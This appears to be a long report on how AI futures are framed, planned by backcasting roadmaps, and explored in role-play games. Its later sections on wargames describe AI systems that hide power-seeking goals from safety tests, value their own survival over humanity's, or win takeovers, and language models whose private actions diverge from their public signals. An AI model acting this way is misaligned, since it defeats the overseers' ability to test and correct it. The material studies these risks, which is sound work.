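The largest set of tests is in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. The institute ran three survey experiments on 7,867 adults in 2022 and 2023. Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. Two of the messages described the people who design an AI system, choose its data, check it and interpret its results. Agreement that AI does not need humans fell by about 4% with one message and 6% with the other, and only one of these changes was statistically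 significant.

These questions were about how AI works, not whether people can change where it leads. FrameWorks Institute did ask about the second. For example, it asked participants how far they agreed that "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI", with separate questions about the government and companies. It also tested messages that began "Together, we can create a better future" against others that only criticised the present. This could have shown whether hopeful wording raises perceived control, at least over bias, but neither the brief nor its methods supplement gives results for those questions. The institute says people came to see AI as something humans can control, but it bases this on focus groups and interviews, which are better for finding ideas than for measuring effects.

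The grammar of a sentence about AI can change whom readers blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about a medical AI whose dangerous advice put many patients in hospital. One version made the AI the agent of the sentences, and the other made it an instrument that people used. Students who read the first version held the company less responsible, and those with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible. The average ratings barely differed, and the effects appeared only in a statistical model that took experience into account. The experiment measured responsibility for something that had already happened. A scenario where "the model escapes" may make a company's choices harder to notice than one where "the company connects the model to the internet, and it copies itself to another server",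 but the experiment did not test this.

A larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found that humanlike wording had little effect on a wider range of opinions. Most of its 815 American participants read neutral articles about AI, either with humanlike language ("how they think") or without it. The wording made little or no difference to their views on whether AI will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

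Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The drop in confidence is relevant to perceived control because people who doubt that a safeguard works have less reason to ask for it. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, which may explain some of the drop. Answers about humans losing control of AI were inconclusive. Those questions asked about things like whether people might become unable to switch off an advanced system, which is different from perceived control.

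The packet was not fatalistic, since one excerpt compared AI with nuclear weapons and then called for "immediate, proactive measures". The study shows that an alarming text can change opinions in one sitting, but it does not show the effect of a text that presents disaster as certain.

One experiment, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, included perceived control in its analysis. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and vividness explained the difference between stories about one victim and stories about many. But the experiment compared kinds of victim and did not compare preventable harms with unpreventable ones.

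### Predictions about a person's own choice

Some forecasts are about the people who hear them. For example, a legislator who reads that "Congress will never agree to this" is reading a prediction of their own vote. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,305 participants, on how people respond to predictions of their own behaviour.

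The experiment used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from philosophy. Each participant could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. Participants were told that the second held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second. Philosophers disagree about whether leaving the dollar is a mistake, because if the predictor is reliable, people who leave it usually find the $3. But these participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, and no AI was making predictions.

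In one experiment, 42–45% of participants left the dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when a random process had filled the box. Predictions by people had a similar effect. When the researchers turned the puzzle into everyday situations, such as a job interview, participants made the equivalent choice 27% of the time with an AI prediction, 37% with a human expert's prediction and 11% with no prediction.

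In the last experiment, participants played five rounds. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, more and more of them did, so its predictions became more accurate. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the second box was empty in every round, so participants may simply have learned to take the dollar.

All four experiments measured people's choices, and in some cases the money they gave up, but not how much control they felt they had over AI's future. The title's claim about narrower futures is an interpretation of those choices. Still, the results suggest that in simulation games it is safer to show players expert forecasts only after they have decided. If a facilitator announces beforehand that experts expect the company's board to put speed first, the people playing the board may follow the forecast.

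Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of inevitability wording inside a scenario exercise. Such a test would be fairly simple. Participants would read the same events in one of two versions, one with phrases such as "it was too late to stop" and the other with the decisions and dates spelled out. Each person would then give the probability of a good outcome with a certain policy and without it. If the gap between the two answers typically varies by 25 points from person to person, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect requires:

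2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 5)² ≈ 392 people per version

An online survey could easily recruit the 800 people this test needs, which is far more than any workshop has. Until someone runs the test, the main reason to use open wording is that it is accurate, and how it affects readers is a reasonable guess.

### One passage written three ways

Hou and colleagues found that content mattered more than style, so replacing "will" with "may" throughout a scenario is unlikely to achieve much. The writer has to add the missing facts. Suppose a scenario reaches the point where AI starts to design its own successors. The writer could present it as fate:

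> By 2028, AI will be designing its own successors. No company can afford to stop, and no government can act in time. The age of human control is ending.

The same moment could become empty reassurance:

> AI is only a tool, and people will always decide how to use it. If we all work together, 2028 will be the year AI starts to benefit everyone.

Or it could be a decision:

> On 6 March 2028, the board of Halden, an AI company, will decide whether its newest model may design the next one. The board can approve the plan, allow only changes that staff can check, or wait six weeks while government inspectors test the model. Halden's closest rival is about two months behind, so waiting would use up most of Halden's lead, and the tests might miss a hidden fault. By law, inspectors can demand access only before training begins, which would be on 20 March under the plan.

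Nobody makes a decision in either of the first two passages. "No company can afford to stop" is a prediction about what several boards will choose. "If we all work together" leaves out who would have to do what, and what they would give up. The reassuring version is also nearly impossible to prove wrong.

In the third passage, different readers can find different things to do. A minister could ask the legislature to extend the inspectors' right of access, and the rival company could offer to wait as well. The writer can still add that the board is 80% likely to approve the plan.

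The deadline for a choice should be real. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings*, Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because their choices later become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. Halden's board could still stop the training in May, but it would have to write off two months of computing, and customers might already have signed contracts for the new model. A writer who invents a deadline to create urgency is manipulating readers, and they will trust the next deadline less.

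Writers can revise single phrases in the same way:

| Phrase | What is missing | More exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The genie is out of the bottle" | Which systems already exist, and what new ones require | "Nobody can recall this model, but its successor needs chips that only a few companies make" |
| "We are in a race" | The size of the lead, and the terms on which others might slow down | "The rival is two months behind and has offered to accept inspections if we do" |
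| "A pause is not going to happen" | How the speaker would vote | "I would vote for a pause, but I expect only thirty senators to join me" |
| "Humans will stay in control" | Which people, and by what means | "Two engineers can shut the system down, and they practise doing so every month" |

### Admitting real constraints

Wording that makes an outcome seem open to choice can mislead as badly as fatalism, because some options have already closed and others were never available to the reader. A city council cannot stop a foreign company from training a model, and a scenario that implies it can will waste the council's time. But the council could decide what to do if the model disrupts local hospitals.

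An exaggerated sense of control can also leave people unprepared. Suppose a government puts all its effort into a treaty that has a 10% chance of success. If officials talk only about how achievable the treaty is, they may neglect the emergency plans they will need in the other 90% of cases. The treaty may still be worth pursuing, but the wording should make clear that the emergency plans need work too.

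The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to explain that AI finds patterns in data, then add that it is not "aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to calm people who had feared that AI would take over. The statement is accurate, but it can give false reassurance, because whether a system is conscious has little to do with whether anyone can control it. An autopilot has no awareness and can still fly a plane into a mountain. People who feel safer for this reason feel more in control without having learned how much control anyone has. Describing who can switch a system off, and when they last tested the switch, would give them a better reason to feel safe or to worry.

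A writer who uses the word "cannot" should check whether it refers to a physical limit, a legal limit or an unwillingness to accept the consequences. "The government cannot inspect the model" might mean that the company has already deleted it, that inspectors have no right of entry, or that ministers fear losing investment. Inspectors can't examine a deleted model, but a legislature can change the law and ministers can change their minds. If the writer thinks such a change almost certainly won't happen, they can give it a probability, such as 2%, and explain why it is so low.

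## Roadmaps that work back from a wanted outcome

A minister who knows that an outcome is still open also needs to know what to do first. A roadmap should set that out, and the usual way to write one is backcasting, which means working backwards from the outcome people want.

### Where backcasting came from

Backcasting grew out of an argument about American energy in the 1970s, when most official planners assumed that consumption would keep growing and asked how to supply it. Amory Lovins, a physicist who worked for Friends of the Earth, proposed a different path based on efficiency and renewable energy in *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?* (1976). He considered the two paths mutually exclusive because commitments to the official one could close off the other.

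John Robinson named the method "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982), where he presented it as a tool for analysing policy. In *Futures under glass* (1990), he proposed using it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead and called it "a recipe for people who hate to predict". It suits problems where people want to change the present trend. Mander et al. (2008) argue that climate change is such a problem, while most forward-looking scenarios extend the forces already at work.

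Governments following an AI roadmap have much less time to act than Robinson had in mind. A power station runs for decades, but AI companies replace their best models within months, so a government that is two years late in taking a step may not get another chance.

### How to work backwards

The group first words the outcome so that a stranger could check on a given day whether it had happened. "AI is safe by 2030" fails this test. The group then lists what must be true just before the outcome happens. If the outcome could happen without an item on the list, either that item is optional or there is another route worth writing down. Something is missing from the list if everything on it could happen and the outcome still not follow. The group repeats this process for each item until it reaches actions that somebody could take next month with the powers they already have.

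Every step needs an actor, a motive, a deadline, a sign of failure and a fallback. Groups most often leave out the motive. A step such as "the leading company shares its safety results" needs an explanation of why the company would want to share them. The sign of failure has to appear while there is still time to react before the deadline. For example, a bill without a committee vote by July is unlikely to become law by December. The fallback should depend on different people from the step it replaces, since a legislature that won't pass one bill probably won't pass a similar one.

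### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries deliberately enter a stand-off in which each could destroy the other's AI computing centres.

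Plan A is a recommendation, but the project also predicts what would happen if governments adopted it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". Rodriguez and Cox report that, under the plan, growth would reach about 85% in 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37.

At its simplest, Plan A is an arms control deal, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* points out. Each country can take its time because it needn't worry that the other is cutting corners. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, so the deal depends mostly on open research, and a secret project could wreck it. Larsen (2026) admits in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that many of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain very uncertain. Both sides must also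 eventually agree on whether a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, can be protected from theft.

American companies would have to give their methods to competitors, and the US government would have to give up a lead it values. China would have to let foreigners see into its laboratories. The United States would probably have to move first, as it did in a simulation game based on a similar plan.

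### Amodei's pacing proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to keep building AI, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes five principles for an American law. Stanton (2026) describes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a leading model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sales. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. A much stronger model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. The law would also moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

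These proposals start from the present and have no dated outcome, so they need some rewriting before they can serve as a roadmap. Amodei (2026) comes closest to setting a target in the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period against that target using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because a company can continue its research with its best existing model, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

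That result comes from one model, but if it is roughly right, the waiting period gains about four months. The plan then depends mostly on the industry-wide limit, which works only if every company obeys it. Amodei accepts this and warns that one company breaking the limit is enough to put the public at risk.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on its successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to a driver near the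 edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. But Häggström wants frontier development to stop, so he and Amodei disagree about the goal as well as the pace.

Other companies would have to accept the same delays, and a president who has resisted regulation would have to sign the law. Amodei also wants cooperation with China on safety. AI was high on the agenda when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to meet in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Amodei welcomes the steps the White House has since taken towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

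### AI Pathways

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, has published two roadmaps, together called AI Pathways. Both run to 2035, and the institute endorses neither. In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems that stay under human oversight and democratic control. The d/acc pathway emphasises decentralised development and defensive technologies. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Beatrice Erkers, who runs the programme behind the project, discussed the trade-offs and how the two pathways might be combined.

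Tool AI depends most on developers leaving out autonomy that customers would pay for, so the company with the best AI agents would lose the most. The d/acc pathway depends on somebody paying for defences that also protect people who don't pay, such as secure software that anyone may copy. It would also take some power away from the largest AI companies.

Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* announced questions about key milestones on the forecasting website Metaculus. Other roadmap writers could do the same with little effort. If forecasters start to think a milestone is unlikely, the plan's supporters hear about it early from people with no stake in the plan.

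These roadmaps can't all be merged into one. Plan A makes AI research public, whereas Amodei wants companies to protect their algorithmic secrets and the United States to keep advanced chips from China. A government that spent 2027 and 2028 tightening secrecy would find it harder to open its laboratories in 2029. Lovins saw the same kind of conflict between energy paths.

### An example: outside testing by 2030

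Suppose a group wants to reach a point by 2030 where no company trains a much stronger model without outside testing. Nobody could check the outcome in that form. "Much stronger" needs a measure, and testers can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet. A better version might read:

> From 1 January 2030, no company in the United States starts a training run with more than three times the computing power of its strongest model until licensed outsiders have tested that model and an agency has approved the run.

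A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training a model. An Anthropic proposal from June, described by Quartz (2026), used a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations and applied only to companies above a certain size. But better algorithms can produce a much stronger model without more computing power, so the agency would need the right to add other triggers. The wording also leaves out Chinese companies. A worldwide version would need China's agreement, which might well be harder to get than anything in the table.

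| Step and deadline | Who acts, and why | Sign of failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2029: the agency holds up a training run until testing is complete | The agency's head, who must publish reasons for each decision | By July, it has approved every request within a day | A state sues to make the agency enforce the law |
| March 2029: testers try out the tests on models with planted faults | Testing firms, which need to pass to get a licence | By December 2028, they are missing most of the faults | Experienced testers from abroad take over |
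| June 2028: the agency publishes test methods and pass marks | Agency scientists and outside evaluators, who want the work and the funding | By January, two teams disagree about the same model | A simple cap on computing power |
| December 2027: Congress passes a law with power to block training | Party leaders, because voters are unhappy about AI | No committee vote by July | State laws, or an agreement between companies |
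| June 2027: two companies publish what access their outside evaluators needed | Companies that already admit evaluators and want rivals to face the same rules | By March, the evaluators still can't see training runs | The evaluators publish their own account |

The group can find the weakest step by estimating both the chance of missing each step if the earlier ones succeed and the chance that its fallback then works. These figures are invented.

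| Step | Chance of missing it | Chance the fallback works | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access report | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Law | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Test methods | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Trial of the tests | 30% | 67% | 10% |
| Holding up a run | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The chance that the whole plan works is then:

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 29%

Without the fallbacks it would be about 7%.

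Of its goals, the group is most likely to miss the law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

A law could also pass and still damage the plan. If Congress overrode state AI laws but gave the agency no power over training, the group would lose a fallback and gain little. The Institute for Law & AI describes one bill already in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, whose Republican sponsor spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier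 Essay*, strongly agrees. The other fallback, an agreement between companies, has some political support. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the leading laboratories to negotiate limits on their pace that third parties could verify, though not as a replacement for legislation.

The test methods are the weakest step, because the fallback is so poor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's proposed framework, which specified how state laws would be overridden in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds and the organisations that would do the assessing. With poor tests, every company could obey the law without anyone learning whether its models had hidden goals.

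Halving the 40% chance that the test methods fail would raise the plan's chances from 29% to 38%, while halving the 30% for the law would raise them to 35%. The estimates are too rough for that difference to mean much, but scientists can start on the methods now. If the law isn't signed until the next president takes office in January 2029, the agency will have less than a year to write the tests, try them out and hold up a run. The group should therefore start on the methods before the law passes, although the table places them after it.

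### Whose good future

A roadmap can hide disagreement about what is good. A security official, a trade union and someone who fears extinction might all support outside testing, and find out only in 2028, when the agency sets the pass marks, that they wanted different things from it. An organiser can reveal the disagreement earlier by asking each participant to describe a version of the outcome they would count as a failure.

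Plan A is detailed enough to provoke this argument early. Rodriguez and Cox describe its social upheaval as "bewildering and scary", though possibly good, and some readers won't want to live in a country where 8% of people have jobs, however safe the AI is. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separates reasons to expect the plan to fail at its goals from reasons to expect it to destroy things the critic cares about. A facilitator can list these two kinds of objection separately, since more evidence may settle objections of the first kind but the second kind calls for bargaining.

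Roadmaps can also present one group's preference as the only good future. Six people wrote Plan A, and the pacing proposals come from the head of a company that those proposals would regulate. In Amodei's good future, democracies stay ahead of China, a goal Chinese officials are unlikely to share. Larsen responds by asking for competing roadmaps of the same depth, including ones for an indefinite halt, domestic regulation before any treaty, limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, and a single international project to build advanced AI.

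More roadmaps help only if they come from different kinds of people. The Foresight Institute's named contributors are mostly technologists and researchers, so its two pathways may share blind spots. An organiser could ask a nurses' union, or a ministry in a country with no large AI company, to describe a good outcome before seeing any expert's version.

A government can begin with steps that several of the five roadmaps share. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* recommends testing policies against a range of futures to find those that work across them, and the UK government published GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* partly for the same purpose. Better test methods would be useful in very different futures. Plan A's inspectors could use them to decide when training may resume, and hospitals could use them to choose software even if AI progress stalled. However, steps acceptable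 in every future tend to be modest. A deal with China would be useful in fewer scenarios, but in some of those it might matter more than everything else.

Critics also object that a roadmap depends on unlikely events and fails if any step is missed. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz tells some of the pessimists to work out an alternative. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't make the plan more likely. Kokotajlo himself doubts that researchers will solve the main safety problems in time. If they don't, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

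Fallbacks don't help if a half-finished plan is more dangerous than no plan. Tom Davidson, whose criticism Larsen discusses, argues that Plan A would leave the world full of "dry tinder". Countries would keep adding computing power that the deal barred them from using for the most dangerous research, and if the deal broke down, they could quickly redirect all of it to that research. Larsen suggests a version of the plan that limits computing power instead. The project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would run about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

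Anyone writing a roadmap should therefore ask, for each step, what would happen if the next one failed. In the testing example, the danger is that work stops after the law passes but before the testing methods exist, because an agency would then officially approve models that nobody knows how to test.

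## Designing and running a role-play game about the AI race

Whoever writes a roadmap decides how everyone else will respond to each step. In a role-play game, other people choose those responses, so the player running a company can refuse to open its laboratories, or the player running a government can refuse to give up its lead.

Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices forecast badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real parties' decisions. But the AI race, unlike those conflicts, has no known outcome to check predictions against.

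### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the best documented of these games. It grew out of unstructured role-plays that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. It usually has four teams, which represent the governments of the United States and China and a technology company from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent.

Each turn represents two years and starts with negotiation, when players can offer each other deals. Each team then commits to its choices without seeing the others'. It picks two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator works out all the results together, tells teams privately about the secret ones and describes the new state of the world.

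Suppose it is 2028, and the American government uses its two actions for visas for foreign AI researchers and a secret operation to read Tencent's research. Tencent announces a safety institute but secretly puts most of its researchers on a more capable model. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power, rolls a die and rules that the operation succeeded. The American players now know that Tencent is racing, but they have used both actions and can't respond until 2030.

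| Rule | Purpose | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Four teams | Keeps attention on those who can build or regulate the strongest AI | Startups, other countries and the public matter much less |
| Two policy actions per turn | Forces teams to decide what deserves their attention | A government can manage only about two big AI policies in two years |
| Secret choices, resolved together | Makes teams guess what their rivals are doing | Rivals often fail to detect a project in time |
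| A technology tree, which sets the order of discoveries | Gives research a cost and a direction | AI advances along a route that the designers can foresee |
| Scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and a budget | Helps the facilitator settle conflicts between teams | A few numbers capture most of an actor's influence |
| "Concerns" that come with new AI products, and a score for global stability | Makes harm build up unless someone deals with it | New AI destabilises society by default |
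| An American election every second turn | Interrupts long-term plans | American policy can swing sharply, while China's is steady |

The designers tried other kinds of team in early games, but players who could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it found little to do and rarely changed the outcome. The facilitator decided what those players could achieve, though, so a trade union or a Taiwanese chip company might do better under a different facilitator. The designers also admit that the game left a gap by including startups only as outside shocks, when in reality startups were producing some of the best AI.

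The technology tree has two branches, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and last level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

### How a game ends

A team can win through military, cyber or diplomatic strength, but some endings count as a loss for everyone, such as when the team that finishes first loses control of its AI. This gives rivals a reason to bargain.

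When a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator rolls dice to decide whether it is safe. More than one team often gets there on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is:

0.7 for one team, 0.7² = 49% for two, and 0.7³ ≈ 34% for three

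A close race therefore tends to end worse than a one-sided one, even if no one attacks. The calculation assumes that the systems are independent and that a safe system cannot contain an unsafe one. Two companies that used the same safety methods would probably succeed or fail together, so a second deployment would add much less risk.

Under an optional rule for treaties, the facilitator privately asks each party whether it is complying or cheating. Cheating is easier if the teams put little effort into verification.

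### What happened in 43 games

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, three facilitators review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. They describe twelve recurring storylines, most of which fit into one typical game.

Early on, players worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, while governments spy on their rivals' research. Companies talk to governments about AI safety but neglect it themselves. Each company moves closer to its own government, and the Chinese teams often spend most of the game at the same table without anyone telling them to. Governments react to problems AI has already caused, and global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side losing the race then attacks the leader. In about a third of the most recent games, competition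 for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. They were most likely when governments recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed a treaty with strong verification. Pausing before the last level of the tree also often helped, because it left time to check that the AI was safe. But teams agreed to slow down or to build AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In almost every game somebody championed AI safety, which often helped but was never enough alone.

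No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI over safety worries, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. If 40 independent groups had all declined to wait, the true rate of waiting could still be as high as about 7%, since 0.93⁴⁰ is about 5%. The turn limit may partly explain why no team waited. Teams often reached this point on the final turn, when waiting meant giving up a win with no later turn in which to benefit. A real board has to deal with the consequences of its decision the following year. An organiser could test this explanation by keeping the number of turns secret, or by playing two more turns after deployment.

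### Whether the patterns come from the game

A pattern that recurs across these games may come from the real incentives of governments and companies. It may also come from the rules, the players or the facilitators, which were much the same in every game.

The designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act first. Slow governments and falling stability are therefore partly a result of the rules.

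The players were mostly people who already knew about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone working or training in AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, and the rest were for groups such as university courses, think tanks and AI companies. Of the 35 games with a physical location, 28 were in Britain or the United States and none was in China. The finding that China takes safety at least as seriously as the United States in the games therefore reflects how mostly European and American players imagine China. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

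The three facilitators also helped to design the game and wrote the study. They compared notes over the years, so their recollections aren't three independent accounts. Some findings repeat their own rulings. For example, they report that nationalising an AI company is harder in America than in China, but that result largely follows from their reasonable ruling that American players must pass an extra check for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company.

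Only 17 of the 43 games have a completed record form. Facilitators had client reports for about a quarter of the games, but otherwise they relied heavily on memory, and dramatic games are easier to remember. The study mostly gives frequencies in vague phrases such as "quite a few games" rather than in numbers.

The facilitators acknowledge most of these limits. They made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts to keep the game interesting, but by 2024 the faster pace had proved more accurate. An organiser can investigate where the other patterns come from by changing one thing at a time.

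| Pattern | Possible source in the game | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments act too late | They have only two actions per turn | Give them four in half of the games |
| Nobody delays deployment | The game is about to end | Hide the number of turns |
| China is careful about safety | Western players imagine it that way | Invite people who have worked in Chinese AI policy |
| Nationalisation fails in America | The facilitator adds a check | Have two lawyers set the odds beforehand |
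| Teams cheat on treaties | Secrecy is part of the rules | Let teams buy inspections that always work |

### A game in which someone plays the AI

In Intelligence Rising, a die roll at the end of the game determines whether the AI is safe, whereas the AI Futures Project settles this at the start of its exercise and has a player act as the AI. The organisation had run the exercise more than 30 times when it described it on the AI 2027 website, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind researchers, congressional staff and journalists among the participants. Groups of 8–14 people play for four hours, starting from April 2027 in the AI 2027 story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it.

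In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Dice determined its values, and Adler got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable as the game went on. Setting the AI's goals at the start, rather than with a roll on the last turn, gives the other players a chance to find evidence of those goals in how it acts. But Adler points out that no human player can plan like a superintelligence. The facilitator has to judge how much better a real one would do, and that judgement may decide the game.

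One participant has described two of these games. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement along the lines of Plan A, and the humans won easily. In the second, which the AIs won easily, China was the worried and competent government, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable.

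The two governments had very different bargaining positions. In the first game, the United States could expect to win the race if talks failed, though with some risk of an AI takeover, so China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China wanted the deal more, but it had less computing power and little to offer in return.

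This account is plausible, but it rests on one game of each kind. The AI's goals are also drawn afresh for each game. If half of the possible draws are dangerous, then half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) one game will have an AI with dangerous goals and the other won't, whatever the governments do. An organiser comparing two starting assumptions should draw the AI's goals once and use them in both games. Kokotajlo also thought China could have played more aggressively. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so an earlier start might also have helped China.

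The second game produced some useful details whatever caused its ending. The AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed its desire for power because they checked mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Missiles also destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the factories make 3 units of computing power a month, that is 3% of a world stock of 100 units, but 15% of the 20 units left after attacks destroy 80.

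### Nineteen campaigners test their methods

Organisers can use the same kind of game to test whether an existing strategy would survive rapid AI progress. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the future welfare of animals, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement. They met in Warsaw in September 2025 and played four rounds over three hours, working in pairs as governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media. The story began in January 2029, with China using an AI system called Golden Wing to raise caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

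Mass campaigns in Africa hardly affected consumers, because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike and briefly succeeded, until AGI made them replaceable and the American government ordered the company to fire them. Relationships were more useful than protests. Sympathetic staff at AI companies grew rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars, and an early coalition helped groups keep working after major funders withdrew.

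One player concluded that ordinary campaigning had "lost all potency" and no longer had time to work. That may be true, but a four-round game can hardly show a slow campaign succeeding. Another player thought the animal groups were "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had worked out a proper strategy, so the game tested the groups' habits more than a plan. A better test would have each group bring a one-page strategy and a prediction, such as "supermarkets in two countries will drop caged chicken by round three". Everyone could then see which step failed, and who or what stopped it.

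Both versions of the animal scenario ended with the United States and China close to war, perhaps mainly because they used rules from an exercise about a US–China race. The organisers would now make players spend more of their actions on animals. They have published their slides, starting scenario and role cards, so another group could make that change and see whether the game ends differently.

### Language models as players

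The Intelligence Rising team took almost four years to run 43 games. Some researchers use language models as players to get more runs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

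Deadlines reversed the results. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. These are small numbers, but designers should take the effect into account. Telling players that a rival is three weeks behind also sets a kind of deadline, and it may affect the ending more than anything the players decide.

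No model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. People sometimes withdraw, as Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. He cites Lamparth and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers with AI players, and they say they don't know why AI players escalate.

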